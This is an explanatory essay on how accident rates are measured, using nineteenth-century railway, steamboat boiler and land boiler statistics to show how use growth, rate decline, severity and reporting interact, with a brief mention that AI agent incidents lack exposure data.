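# How Accident Rates Fell as Railways, Boilers and Airlines Grew, and What a Comparable Rate for AI Agents Would Require

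## What an accident rate measures

An accident rate is the number of accidents in a period divided by the amount of use in that period, such as crashes per million miles or explosions per thousand boilers in a year. Statisticians have calculated such rates for railways since the mid-nineteenth century, and governments now publish them for most forms of transport. Rates are needed because a technology can kill more people every year while becoming safer for each person who uses it. *The turning point in the number of traffic fatalities* (Brüde and Elvik, 2015) reports that deaths per kilometre driven on Norwegian roads fell by 2.8 per cent a year between 1952 and 1970, but traffic grew so fast that yearly deaths rose to a peak of 560.

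Records for steamboats, land boilers, railways and airlines cover enough time to compare how fast use grew with how fast the accident rate fell. The same comparison would be useful for AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions through tools, such as running code or changing files, over many steps with limited supervision. But incident counts for agents seldom come with any measure of use.

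### Counts, rates and severity

An official British railway return for 1841, reproduced on The Peel Web, lists 28 accidents and 22 deaths in the last five months of 1840, and 29 accidents and 24 deaths in the whole of 1841. From these counts, it concludes that accidents had considerably diminished. That may well be right, but the counts don't account for changes in traffic. Much of the fall in monthly accidents would have happened without any change in safety if traffic had halved in the meantime, while the railways would have improved by more than the counts suggest if traffic had doubled.

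The missing quantity is exposure, the amount of use in which an accident could happen. A rate divides the count of harms by exposure. Severity, the average harm per accident, can change separately from both. In the 1841 return, the number of people injured per accident fell from nearly five to about two and a half, while deaths per accident hardly changed.

Nilsson (2004), in *Traffic Safety Dimensions and the Power Model*, a Swedish thesis on road safety, joins the three quantities in one line:

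total harm = exposure × (accidents ÷ exposure) × (harm ÷ accidents)

The numerator of each fraction is the denominator of the next, so everything cancels except the harm, and the equation is true by arithmetic. It is useful for sorting causes. Less driving lowers exposure, and lower speeds reduce both the accident rate and severity. A change in the mix of traffic can alter severity alone. In Swedish police records for 1999, 1.9 per cent of the people hurt in collisions with a passenger car died, compared with 5.4 per cent of those hurt in collisions with a lorry. Researchers still use these three factors to assess self-driving vehicles, under the names exposure, risk and consequence, according to Connected Automated Driving's *Traffic safety* guidance of May 2025.

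### Growth against decline

Write H for total harm, E for exposure, r for the accident rate and s for severity, so that H = E × r × s. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the yearly changes then simply add up:

yearly growth of H = g − d + yearly growth of s

The growth rate g is ln(later exposure ÷ earlier exposure) divided by the number of years between them. The decline rate d is ln(earlier accident rate ÷ later accident rate) divided by the same number of years. If severity stays constant, the last term is zero, so total harm rises when g exceeds d and falls when d exceeds g.

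Exposure doubles in about 0.69 ÷ g years and the accident rate halves in about 0.69 ÷ d years, so deaths keep rising as long as exposure doubles faster than the rate halves. An invented transport system starts with 10 million journeys a year and 10 accidents per million journeys, and each accident kills two people. Journeys double every five years for the first ten years (g = 0.139) and every twenty years after that (g = 0.035). The accident rate halves every ten years throughout (d = 0.069).

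| Year | Journeys (millions) | Accidents per million journeys | Accidents | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 100 | 200 |
| 10 | 40 | 5 | 200 | 400 |
| 20 | 57 | 2.5 | 141 | 283 |

Safety improved at the same pace in both decades, but deaths doubled in the first and fell by almost a third in the second. The difference was entirely due to traffic, which grew faster in the first decade.

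A fall in accidents per journey makes passengers safer only if severity has not risen enough to offset it. Suppose the vehicles had also grown larger, so that by year 10 each accident killed four people instead of two. Deaths that year would have been 800, and the risk of death on a journey would still have been 20 per million, the same as at the start, although the accident rate had halved.

*The Evolution of Mobility and Road Safety* (Koornstra, 1992) used the balance rule to explain why road deaths in industrial countries rose until about 1970 and then fell. *Towards a general theory of the relationship between exposure and risk* (Elvik, 2014) describes the borderline case, where g equals d. A driver who meets three times as many hazardous situations as before, but has a third as many accidents per situation, has the same number of accidents per year.

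Researchers disagree about whether the peak in deaths was inevitable. The Dutch researcher Siem Oppe modelled traffic as an S-shaped curve that levels off, and the death rate as falling by a fixed percentage each year. On those assumptions traffic growth, g, must eventually drop below the death rate's yearly decline, d, and Oppe held that the fall in deaths needed no special explanation. Brüde and Elvik object that a steadily falling death rate does not by itself guarantee a peak. If traffic grew by 6 per cent a year for ever and the death rate fell by 5 per cent, deaths would never stop rising. They also tested Oppe's view by fitting curves to the years before the peak and extending them. For Norway this gave a peak of 611 deaths in 1985, fifteen years after the real one. The death rate there fell by 5.2 per cent a year after 1970, compared with 2.8 per cent before. Denmark fitted Oppe's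 view better, since its early trends put the peak within a year of the true date, but across six countries the evidence favoured a change of trend. The date of a peak therefore cannot be predicted from a falling accident rate alone, and d itself may change.

### The choice of denominator

The same accidents give different rates when the unit of exposure changes, and the difference can reverse a conclusion. William Farr, the first statistician at England's General Register Office, worked through an early example in his *Letter to the Registrar General on the Causes of Death in England* for 1868. He had in mind a popular saying that a first-class railway carriage was the safest place to be.

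Farr first calculated the risk of dying on one journey. Railway companies in England and Wales reported an average of 35 passenger deaths a year for 1866 to 1868. Passengers made about 250.6 million ordinary journeys in 1867, and Farr added an allowance for journeys by 84,418 season-ticket holders. The chance of death came to 0.12 in a million, or odds of more than eight million to one in the passenger's favour. Farr calculated that a fair premium for £1,000 of life insurance on a single journey was an eighth of a farthing.

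He then pointed out that people were comparing this figure with death rates for a whole year, while an average railway journey covered 9.6 miles and took about half an hour. A year has 17,520 half-hours, and 17,520 times 0.12 in a million is about 2 in 1,000. On this yearly basis, the carriage was no longer the safest place imaginable, because a group of people who spent the entire year in trains would lose about 2 in every 1,000 to railway accidents, on top of the 10 per 1,000 who died each year of all causes at the age of thirty.

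Since passengers don't travel continuously, Farr also calculated the risk for a season-ticket holder who travelled for an hour a day on 300 days a year. This travel added less than 1 in 10,000 to his yearly risk, an amount Farr thought people accepted every day without hesitation. All three of Farr's figures are correct. A traveller buying a ticket needs the rate per journey, while the rate per year of continuous travel allows a comparison with staying at home. *Accidents*, an American discussion of railway statistics, also calculated the risk of continuous travel, for a passenger riding at 40 miles an hour, who could expect 142 years of travel per death. It acknowledged that nobody travels this way and preferred to state the risk of a 100-mile trip, which was 1 in 497,000.

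Accident rates per hour and per kilometre can give different comparisons when vehicles travel at different speeds. In European figures from the 1990s that Nilsson reprints, air and bus travel had the same death rate per kilometre, 0.08 per 100 million person-kilometres. Per hour, the death rate for air travel was about 18 times that for bus travel, because aircraft travel much farther in an hour. Air travel had a tenth of the death rate of car travel per kilometre, but a slightly higher rate per hour.

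The choice of unit affects the trend in an accident rate as well as its level. Farr noted that one passenger had died for every 944,550 journeys in 1840–3, so the risk per journey had fallen roughly ninefold by 1866–8. The risk per mile had fallen only about fivefold, because the early journeys averaged 18 miles, almost twice the later length. Over some 25 years, the decline rate is about 8.5 per cent a year by the journey and 6 per cent by the mile. The gap is the rate at which the average journey got shorter. The number of journeys grew faster than the number of miles by the same margin, so measuring by the journey raises both the growth rate g and the decline rate d by the same amount. The difference g − d is the same in either unit because the number of deaths doesn't depend on the unit. One can therefore compare g − d across technologies with very different units, whereas a decline rate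 is hard to interpret without its unit.

The best unit depends on where the danger lies. Distance suits hazards spread along a route, such as faulty track or other vehicles, because a trip twice as long meets about twice as many. Trips are better where the danger is concentrated at the start and end. A long flight has one take-off and one landing, like a short one, which is the main reason the statistician Arnold Barnett measures airline safety in deaths per boarding. Hours are the fairest basis for comparing activities of very different speeds, and *Use of different exposure metrics for understanding multi-modal travel injury risk* recommends considering them because they reflect the time a person spends at risk. A factory boiler makes no trips and covers no distance, so the practical unit is the boiler-year, which is one boiler in service for one year. This unit gives a boiler that is lit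 once a month the same weight as one that runs day and night.

In practice, people often divide accidents by whatever has already been counted. The US Bureau of Transportation Statistics found federal safety programmes dividing by vehicle-miles, flight hours and numbers of workers. Some divided deaths by vehicle-miles, so a mile driven by a full bus counted the same as a mile driven by an empty one. When no single unit is clearly right, it is sensible to report two. A National Academies study of travel to American schools reported deaths and injuries both per mile and per trip.

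Elvik points out that the accident rate of a machine or a driver can change with the amount of use. In a study he cites, drivers who covered about 1,300 kilometres a year had 72.4 accidents per million kilometres, while drivers who covered about 25,500 had 5.8. The first group's rate was about twelve times as high, but its members had fewer accidents per year, 0.092 each against 0.148. Elvik attributes the pattern mostly to learning, which experience curves model by relating the accident rate to total past use. Frequent drivers may also use safer roads. Whatever the reason, multiplying the current rate by a much larger future amount of use gives a poor forecast of future accidents.

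When an accident needs two parties, its rate can be measured per vehicle or per encounter. If traffic on an undivided road grows tenfold, oncoming vehicles pass each other a hundred times as often. Accidents between vehicles grow about 12.6-fold, according to a model that Elvik quotes, so the rate rises by about a quarter per vehicle but falls by about seven-eighths per encounter. A driver would care about the rate per vehicle, while an engineer studying how well drivers handle each encounter would use the rate per encounter.

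### The reporting share

We have assumed so far that the numerator includes every accident. The number of recorded accidents equals the true number times the reporting share, which is the fraction of accidents that somebody detects and writes down. The yearly growth of a recorded rate is therefore the growth of the reporting share minus d. If reporting improves faster than safety does, the recorded rate rises while the true rate falls.

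Farr found that railway deaths were incompletely reported. The death registers for England and Wales contained 797 people killed on railways in 1868, but the companies had reported 150 to the Board of Trade, the government department that collected their figures. Suicides accounted for only 24 of the difference. Farr also subtracted 53 passengers and 34 people who were trespassing or using level crossings, and concluded that the remaining 686 must have been chiefly workers of the companies and their contractors. He explained that the law did not require many of the companies to report workers' deaths, and that probably none reported people who died some weeks after an injury. Julian Champkin, writing for the Royal Statistical Society (2013), instead accuses the companies of fudging the figures.

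The returns for passengers were better, and Farr accepted them as understated but usable. Over three years the companies reported 1,557 injuries and 68 deaths among passengers in accidents for which the companies were to blame, or about 23 injuries for each death. For accidents that they blamed on the passengers themselves, they reported 37 deaths and only 16 injuries, which Farr recognised as impossible. Minor injuries are more easily left out of records than deaths. The same happens on roads, where Nilsson notes that people report many more slight-injury accidents to researchers than the police, hospitals or insurers have on file. This is one reason to prefer deaths as the numerator in a long comparison, although it leaves far fewer events to count.

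A low reporting share does not distort the trend in an accident rate as long as the share stays constant. If companies always report one death in five, the recorded rate is a fifth of the true rate, but its yearly percentage decline is still correct. The trend becomes misleading when the share changes, and on British railways the law soon changed it. The Regulation of Railways Act 1871, as published in the Irish Statute Book, required companies to report any accident that caused death or injury "to any person whomsoever". Had they all complied at once, recorded deaths would have risen about fivefold with no change in actual deaths, enough to hide 27 years of improvement at 6 per cent a year.

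Farr was also wary of this problem in his medical statistics. Recorded deaths from syphilis in England rose from 1,089 in 1859 to 1,886 in 1868, but he declined to say that the disease had become more deadly, because families and doctors had long concealed it and might have been concealing it less. He had no second source to check. Parliament created one for railway deaths with the Railway Regulation Act (Returns of Signal Arrangements, Working, &c.) 1873, which required coroners in England and Ireland to send the government their own return of any railway death within seven days after the inquest, even if the person had died later of their injuries.

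## Steamboat boiler explosions per person-mile, 1825 to 1860

In the first half of the nineteenth century, steamboats carried passengers and freight along the Mississippi, the Ohio and their tributaries, which Americans called the western rivers. Their high-pressure boilers sometimes burst and killed dozens of people at once. Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* counts 185 steamboats that blew up on these rivers over three decades, compared with 45 in the rest of the country. The explosions led to the first federal safety law in the United States.

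Louis Hunter, who wrote the standard history of the western steamboat in 1949, complained that he could not compare the risk of steamboat travel with that of modern transport because he lacked figures for mileage and passengers. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi made the comparison in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (1994), using data that Denault had compiled for his doctoral dissertation.

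### Rebuilding the numerator and the denominator

Earlier historians counted explosions using newspapers and government reports. Denault corrected and extended their counts with two directories of vessels, one of which lists American merchant steamers lost between 1790 and 1868. To measure exposure, he took estimates of the fleet's tonnage and of the miles travelled by passengers and crew from the economic historians Haites, Mak and Walton, and updated them using a newer edition of the list of lost steamers. The unit is the person-mile, which counts crew and passengers equally.

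Langlois and colleagues give yearly explosion rates but not counts. Multiplying each rate by that year's person-miles gives the number of explosions. In 1825 passengers travelled 30.6 million miles and crews 19.7 million, for a total of 50.3 million person-miles. At 0.07952 explosions per million person-miles, that is 4.0 explosions. The same calculation gives 5, 3, 3 and 2 for the next four years, for a total of 17 from 1825 to 1829.

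The method yields whole numbers of explosions and deaths in every year except 1830, where the traffic figures are identical to those for 1828. With that traffic, 1830 would have had 10.2 explosions and 116.8 deaths. Traffic of about 149 million person-miles, which falls between the figures for 1829 and 1831, would give 15 explosions and 171 deaths at the printed rates. The table below uses the corrected figure.

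| Years | Person-miles (millions) | Explosions | Deaths | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles | Deaths per explosion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1825–29 | 449 | 17 | 88 | 37.9 | 196 | 5.2 |
| 1830–34 | 1,114 | 31 | 301 | 27.8 | 270 | 9.7 |
| 1835–39 | 2,731 | 54 | 679 | 19.8 | 249 | 12.6 |
| 1840–44 | 4,129 | 41 | 292 | 9.9 | 71 | 7.1 |
| 1845–49 | 6,584 | 61 | 547 | 9.3 | 83 | 9.0 |
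| 1850–52 | 5,452 | 42 | 644 | 7.7 | 118 | 15.3 |
| 1853–55 | 7,046 | 22 | 176 | 3.1 | 25 | 8.0 |
| 1856–60 | 13,706 | 25 | 402 | 1.8 | 29 | 16.1 |

One period in the table ends in 1852 because a new safety law took effect on the western rivers in January 1853. Explosions per person-mile fell from each period to the next. Deaths per person-mile were much more erratic, and just before the new law they were only 40 per cent lower than in the late 1820s.

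A census official recorded 46 boats at Louisville in 1850, which Atack (1999), in *Quantitative and Qualitative Evidence in the Weaving of Business and Economic History*, describes as about a tenth of the western fleet. That implies a fleet of some 460 boats. Sixteen boilers exploded that year, roughly one for every thirty boats, a danger that a rate per billion miles can make look remote. The risk per boiler, the usual measure on land, was lower because a large boat carried up to seven boilers.

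### Growth, decline and severity

Pooling five years at each end of the series reduces the effect of any single bad year. The midpoints of the two periods, 1827 and 1858, are 31 years apart.

Traffic grew from 449 to 13,706 million person-miles, or 30.5-fold:

g = ln(13,706 ÷ 449) ÷ 31 = 3.42 ÷ 31 = 0.110, or 11.0 per cent a year

Explosions per billion person-miles fell from 37.9 to 1.82, or about 21-fold:

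d = ln(37.9 ÷ 1.82) ÷ 31 = 3.03 ÷ 31 = 0.098, or 9.8 per cent a year

Person-miles grew slightly faster than explosions per person-mile fell, so the number of explosions rose from 17 to 25. With counts this small, chance alone could move d by about two percentage points either way, so the data can't show that g was larger than d.

Deaths rose from 88 to 402, because the average explosion killed 5.2 people in the first period and 16.1 in the last. Deaths per explosion therefore grew by ln(16.1 ÷ 5.2) ÷ 31, or 3.7 per cent a year. Adding this to the gap between g and d gives 11.0 − 9.8 + 3.7 = 4.9 per cent a year, which is the actual growth in deaths. Explosions per person-mile fell 21-fold, but for a person on board, the risk per mile of dying in one fell only 6.7-fold, or 6.1 per cent a year.

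Boats became larger over the period and carried more people per ton, which probably explains much of the rise in severity. Carrying more people also lowers the explosion rate without making boilers any safer. If a boat takes on twice as many people, its person-miles double, so the same boiler risk produces half as many explosions per person-mile. Deaths per person-mile don't have this distortion, because each explosion also exposes twice as many people and the two effects cancel.

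The severity figures also depend heavily on a few disasters. Five explosions killed ten people in 1853, while seven killed 137 in 1859. The steamboat *Moselle* blew up near Cincinnati in April 1838 and killed 151 people, more than half of that year's deaths. The *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi in 1865, five years after the series ends, and killed over 1,500, according to the encyclopedia article *Steamboat Act of 1852*. That is about half the roughly 3,130 deaths from all 293 explosions recorded between 1825 and 1860.

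### Why boilers burst, and what changed

Most explosions happened at or near a landing. Captains kept the fires burning while passengers and freight came aboard, because building up steam again at each stop would have taken extra time. But the pumps that fed water to the boilers ran off the main drive shaft, so they stopped when the boat did. The water level then fell, and metal no longer covered by water overheated and weakened.

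Boatmen knew from experience that low water and explosions went together, but their explanations were poor. Some thought that water in an overheated boiler split into hydrogen and oxygen, and that the hydrogen exploded. Others thought that water pumped into a boiler full of very hot steam flashed into vapour at enormous pressure. After the *Helen McGregor* blew up near Memphis in 1830 and killed about 60 people, the Treasury paid the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts, to investigate. Historians regard this as the first federal grant for scientific research.

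Between 1831 and 1836 a team under Alexander Dallas Bache, a professor of natural philosophy, ran experiments on steam and boiler iron, and blew up test boilers in a quarry. They found that water did not decompose inside a boiler. Injecting water into hot, dry steam lowered the pressure, and injecting more lowered it further. They also showed that a boiler could explode without any sudden rise in pressure. Their report also covered the faults of water gauges and the quality of wrought iron. The printers made only 500 separate copies, and few people on the rivers read it. In 1849 the Commissioner of Patents published long extracts in a report with a print run of 10,000.

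Practical improvements came mostly from boilermakers and mechanics. The "doctor" pump, which owners adopted widely in the years before 1852, could feed the boilers while the boat was at the landing, which removed a main cause of low water. Around 1850, after glassmakers found a glass that steam did not cloud, glass tubes that showed the water level directly replaced test taps. Builders also replaced the cast-iron ends of boilers with wrought iron. Langlois and colleagues suggest that a change in ownership also helped. Boats with five or more owners fell from 24 per cent of the fleet in 1830 to 14 per cent in 1860, and an owner with a larger stake has more reason to train and supervise the crew. This is plausible, but the share first rose to 32 per cent in 1840, during a decade when the explosion rate was falling fast, and the regressions do not include ownership.

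### The laws of 1838 and 1852

In July 1838, three months after the *Moselle* disaster, the U.S. Congress passed *An Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers* on steam vessels. Owners had to have their boilers inspected every six months and pay the inspector five dollars each time. The inspector certified whether he thought the boilers were sound, but the act prescribed no test. When a boat stopped, its master had to open the safety valve to keep the steam pressure down. Crew members whose negligence caused a death faced up to ten years' hard labour for manslaughter, and in lawsuits a burst boiler counted as evidence of negligence unless the owner could show otherwise.

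Mashaw (2008) explains why contemporaries thought the law a failure. Owners could choose among inspectors in several districts, and the inspectors competed for their fees. Federal prosecutors brought only 18 cases in ten years and won nine convictions. The government later reduced or cancelled the penalty in six of those nine. The safety valve rule may even have caused explosions, since opening a valve by hand could trigger one under some conditions.

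In August 1852 the U.S. Congress passed a much stricter law for passenger steamers. Salaried inspectors now tested every boiler once a year by filling it with water and raising the pressure to one and a half times the working limit, so that a weak boiler would fail before it held steam. The limit for a new high-pressure boiler of standard size was 110 pounds per square inch. To prevent explosions during stops, boats had to provide feed water "at all times, whether such vessel is in motion or not". Inspectors also licensed engineers and pilots, and could revoke a licence for negligence. The act exempted ferries and tugs, and boats that carried only freight stayed under the old law.

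The law's supporters soon announced success. A letter in Scientific American's *The New Steamboat Law* claimed that no passenger had died on the Mississippi or its tributaries in the first seven months of 1853, while more than 500 people had been killed in the same months of 1852. Denault's series shows a smaller fall, from 238 explosion deaths in 1852 to 10 in 1853, but the letter may include other kinds of accident. The new board of inspectors also reported a sharp fall in explosions, but declined to say whether the law or luck was responsible.

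According to later official figures, 1,571 people died on the western rivers in the five years before the act and 315 in the five years after. Mashaw warns that the earlier number came from newspapers, which in the late 1850s reported nearly twice as many deaths as the inspectors did. Even with the earlier number halved to allow for this, deaths fell by 60 per cent while traffic was growing.

### Separating the law from the trend

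A fall after 1852 could be a continuation of the earlier decline. To separate any effect of the new law from that decline, Langlois and colleagues fitted a regression to the logarithm of explosions per million person-miles. It included the year, the average age of the fleet, the average number of people on a boat, and an indicator equal to 1 from 1853 to 1860 and 0 before. The indicator's coefficient measures the step in the rate when the law came into force, after allowing for the other three variables.

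The step in the natural logarithm of the rate per person-mile was −1.05 for explosions and −1.76 for deaths. The law's arrival therefore coincided with falls of about 65 per cent in explosions and 83 per cent in deaths, relative to the levels the model would otherwise predict. Moving the step to 1848 or 1850 produced no significant effect, and moving it to 1854 or 1856 produced a weaker one. A second model, designed for counts of events, also showed large and significant falls.

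The coefficients on the year were −0.176 for explosions and −0.190 for deaths, which would mean declines of 16 and 17 per cent a year if age and load had stayed constant. These estimates deserve less weight because the estimated effect of load varies from 4.13 in the main model to 0.36 in a regression on the years before 1852 and −15.0 in one on the years from 1852. Load and fleet age both tended to rise over time, and 36 yearly observations are too few to separate their effects.

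Langlois and colleagues found no significant effect of the 1838 law in any version of their analysis, but they did not print the coefficient. The raw rate fell by 56 per cent around that date, from 53 explosions in 2,324 million person-miles during 1834–1838 to 39 in 3,882 million over the next five years. This was somewhat more than the long-run trend would produce. Mashaw's account of the inspections gives good reason to doubt that they caused the fall, but without the coefficient, readers cannot conclude that the law had no effect.

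Another check, the Chow test, is used to judge whether a single equation fits the whole period or whether the years before and after a given date need separate ones. Langlois and colleagues report a test statistic of 5.31, against a threshold of 2.71. They subtracted a number they should have added, and the correct value is about 3.9, which still supports using separate equations. However, they count 1852 among the years after the law, although inspections on the western rivers began only in 1853, and they fit four coefficients to just the last nine years.

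They also projected the pre-law equation forward to estimate explosion rates without the act. Multiplying those rates by actual traffic gives about 131 explosions from 1853 to 1860, compared with 47 in the yearly counts recovered from the series. The projected rate was more than four times the actual rate in 1853 but only 1.7 times in 1860, because the projection kept falling while the actual rate hardly changed after its initial drop. This suggests that the law brought forward much of a decline that would have happened anyway. But the projection is only as reliable as the pre-law equation, which nobody can check against boats the law didn't cover. Comparing passenger steamers with the exempt freight boats would have been a better test.

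John Burke, a historian of technology, argued in 1966 that steamboats killed growing numbers of people while Americans resisted federal interference with private property, until public outrage and the work of scientists changed their minds. Mashaw finds little evidence for the resistance on constitutional grounds Burke describes. Langlois and colleagues dispute Burke's premise that the unregulated system was failing, since boats had been getting safer per person-mile from the start. Steamboat owners told Congress much the same in 1840, when they protested against regulation of a business whose safety, they said, was constantly improving.

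The two accounts measure different things. Between 1825–29 and 1848–52, explosions rose from 17 to 69 and deaths from 88 to 899, which is the growing toll that Burke describes. Over the same years, explosions per person-mile fell by 6.7 per cent a year, as Langlois and colleagues would expect, but deaths per person-mile fell by only 2.7 per cent a year. Between 1848–52 and 1856–60, periods whose midpoints are eight years apart, the explosion rate fell by almost 19 per cent a year. On a logarithmic scale, that was about half of the whole improvement in the explosion rate. Boats were becoming safer before effective regulation, but the description of steady progress fits explosions better than deaths.

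It is harder to tell how much of the later fall the law caused. The doctor pump and the new gauges spread just before 1852, and the average western steamboat was little more than three years old, so equipment fitted to new boats around 1850 would have reached most of the fleet by the mid-1850s without any inspections. The law then required much the same equipment. It also combined several measures. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) lists changes to the engineering workforce, new devices and a new bureaucracy. Langlois and colleagues consider the water-pressure tests especially important, but a regression that treats the law as a single step cannot separate the effects of its parts.

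Langlois and colleagues suggest that federal research may have done more for safety than federal rules. A critic of Mashaw in the Claremont Review of Books agrees, arguing that owners already had strong reasons not to kill their customers and lacked only the knowledge to prevent it. By 1842 insurers had stopped covering boats against boiler explosions, so owners bore the loss of the vessel. But they paid little for the deaths, because injured passengers seldom sued and many owners had no money to pay damages. The timing also weakens the case for research. The Franklin Institute's findings reached a wide readership in 1849, yet the explosion rate fell only from 9.3 per billion person-miles in 1845–49 to 7.7 in 1850–52, before dropping to 3.1 under the new law. Research probably improved safety mainly by showing Congress what to require.

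### Weak points in the data and the unit

The 1994 paper is a first draft, and a few of its figures are inconsistent. Its explosion rates for 1854 and 1856, for example, are about a tenth higher in the comparison with the projection than in the main series. Its death counts deserve more caution than its explosion counts, because newspapers exaggerated deaths and a list of lost vessels can correct the number of boats but not the number of deaths.

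The series also leaves out most river dangers. Paskoff notes in *Troubled Waters* that snags, sandbars and other river hazards caused the most steamboat disasters, and Atack reports that about 40 per cent of the boats built before 1849 ended in an accident, most of them on snags. In 1852 Davis Embree, a captain who later became a supervising inspector, told Congress that fewer than one traveller in a thousand was killed or wounded in a journey of a thousand miles. That is fewer than 1,000 casualties per billion person-miles, compared with 117 deaths per billion from explosions that year.

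This makes comparisons with other transport difficult. Langlois and colleagues set the steamboat figures beside American car travel, which killed 182 people per billion vehicle-miles in the mid-1920s and 26 in 1987. The two ranges are very similar, but the car figures include every kind of crash and are per vehicle-mile, not per person-mile. Langlois and colleagues also cite the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railway regulator, for a figure of 57 passenger deaths per billion passenger-miles on American railways in 1900. That looks too high, because *Accidents*, the American discussion of railway statistics, gives a risk for a 100-mile trip that works out at about 20 deaths per billion miles.

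The exposure estimates matter most for the growth rate g and the decline rate d. Measured in person-miles, traffic grew by 11.0 per cent a year (g) and explosions per person-mile fell by 9.8 per cent (d). Person-miles rest on assumptions about how fast the boats travelled, how many days they ran and how full they were, whereas tonnage comes more directly from lists of vessels. Measured by tonnage in service, traffic grew by 7.9 per cent a year and explosions per ton fell by 6.6 per cent. Both rates are about three points lower than those in person-miles because person-miles per ton rose 2.7-fold between the first and last periods, but the gap between them is about the same.

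## Explosions per boiler in service on land

Calculating explosions per boiler-year for factories and other users on land requires both a list of explosions and a count of the boilers in use. For most of the nineteenth century, Britain and the United States had a list of explosions but no count of boilers.

The danger grew as working pressures rose. Bartrip (1980), in *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain*, reports that eighteenth-century boilers rarely worked above 10 pounds per square inch and seldom exploded. Early in the nineteenth century, Richard Trevithick and others began to use pressures above 30 pounds, and it was not unusual for users to put bricks on the safety valve to raise the pressure further. Recorded explosions of British land boilers rose from 14 in 1800–19 to 104 in the 1840s and 483 in the 1860s, although better recording accounts for part of the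 increase.

### Lists of explosions without a count of boilers

Edward Marten, the chief engineer of a boiler insurance company in the English Midlands, found so few reliable records that he compiled his own. *Records of Steam Boiler Explosions* (Marten, 1872) describes the index he gave to the Institution of Mechanical Engineers in 1866. The index lists 1,046 explosions and 4,076 deaths, and includes 320 marine boilers. Marten could not give a cause for 397 of the explosions. He thought the "haystack" boiler, a large round vessel with a weak bottom, had perhaps exploded more often than any other type. But most of those explosions went unrecorded because they happened in isolated places at collieries and did little damage. Harmful explosions were more likely to be recorded, so the index's average of almost four deaths per explosion is probably too high.

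The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company kept the best-known list of boiler explosions in the United States. It recorded 170 explosions in 1880 that killed 259 people and injured 555, according to Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*. Sawmills and other woodworking plants had 47 of the explosions, more than any other class of user. Nobody had counted how many boilers these plants used, so the figure doesn't prove that their boilers were unusually dangerous.

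Hartford Steam Boiler took most of its reports from newspapers. The company's summary for 1889, in *The Locomotive*, explains that when several boilers exploded together, it counted each one separately. This could raise a year's total substantially. In 1894, thirty-six boilers exploded together at Shamokin, Pennsylvania, a number equal to a fifth of all the explosions the company had counted in 1889.

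British engineers who gave evidence to a parliamentary committee in 1870 could only estimate that between 100,000 and 200,000 boilers were in use. By 1888 a Board of Trade official had drafted a bill to register and inspect land boilers, according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates. Parliament did not create the register, which would have supplied the denominator needed to calculate an explosion rate. In an answer printed in Hansard for June 1895, James Bryce, the president of the Board of Trade, admitted that he had "no certain information" on the number of boilers. Lord Charles Beresford was still asking for the number in 1902, and the return of boiler accidents that the House of Commons ordered for him had a column for the "estimated number of boilers in use", according to Hansard.

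France did better because its government had regulated boilers since 1823, when the country had only a few hundred steam engines. Fressoz explains in *The Political Economy of Safety Standards* that the state mining engineers who checked the boilers also compiled precise statistics.

### Insurers and their own boilers

Insurers and inspection associations knew how many boilers they covered, because they charged for each one. The first was the Manchester Steam Users' Association, which the engineer William Fairbairn and local manufacturers formally established in 1855. It charged members 30 shillings a year for each boiler it inspected, and Fairbairn hoped it would remove any pretext for government inspection. The association refused to sell insurance because it believed insured owners would become careless.

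Many owners wanted the insurance. In 1859 the association's chief engineer left to help found a company that sold inspection and insurance together. The association yielded to this demand in 1864 and began to guarantee the boilers it inspected, but in 1865 it had fewer than 2,000 boilers, while the company covered more than 10,000. The Hartford company brought the business to the United States in 1866 and had no American competitor until 1883, according to *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting* (Fitch, 1916). Hartford must therefore be the insurer in Scientific American's *Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance*, which reported slight damage to one of the insurer's 2,500 boilers during a month in 1869.

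These companies spent much of their income on preventing explosions. One British insurer charged 17 shillings a year to inspect a boiler and 3 shillings to insure it. Fitch estimated that inspections cost about half of what American insurers collected in premiums. British companies typically visited a boiler five times a year and examined the inside on one of those visits, while French state engineers visited once and looked only at the outside. British insurers also charged more for older boilers, which gave owners a reason to replace them.

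In the 1860s, Fressoz reports, about 6 in every 10,000 British boilers exploded each year, but only about 2 in every 10,000 of those that insurers inspected. Alfred Emmott, a member of Parliament and a director of a boiler insurance company, made a similar comparison in a 1900 speech printed in Hansard. He counted about seven explosions a year among inspected boilers and at least 21 among the rest. He could separate the two groups because the law by then required owners to report every explosion. On the official form, reproduced in the Irish Statute Book, they had to state who had last inspected or insured the boiler.

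Emmott thought insurers covered 90,000 to 100,000 of Britain's roughly 150,000 boilers, but also made the comparison on the cautious assumption that they covered only half of the boilers. The table below gives both versions. Its figures for the 1860s are based on the assumption that insurers and associations covered 20,000 of 90,000 boilers, which is close to estimates from the time.

| Period | Share inspected | Explosions per 10,000 inspected boilers | Explosions per 10,000 other boilers | Explosions per 10,000 boilers overall |
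|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1860s | 22% | 2 | 7.1 | 6 |
| Late 1890s, if 75,000 inspected | 50% | 0.9 | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| Late 1890s, if 95,000 inspected | 63% | 0.7 | 3.8 | 1.9 |

### Whether inspection worked

Uninspected boilers exploded three to five times as often as inspected ones, but careful owners may have been more likely to buy insurance. Bartrip cites evidence of this from the 1870 inquiry. Insurers also rejected bad boilers. The chairman of the National Boiler Insurance Company told the inquiry that some of the boilers it had rejected stayed in use, sometimes with disastrous results. Any explosion among them counted against the uninspected group, even though an inspector had seen the boiler and recognised the danger. Such selection would produce a gap even if inspection had no effect.

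The spread of insurance does not show whether inspection made boilers safer. Coverage rose from about a fifth of boilers to at least half, and the overall explosion rate fell by 69 per cent, which was more than the fall among either insured or uninsured boilers. This would be expected if inspection made the newly insured boilers safer. It would also be expected if inspection did nothing and boilers became safer only because manufacturers built them better. The newly insured boilers would then have been the best of the uninsured ones, but worse than those already insured. Moving them would have raised the average explosion rate in both groups, so each group's rate would have fallen by less than the overall rate.

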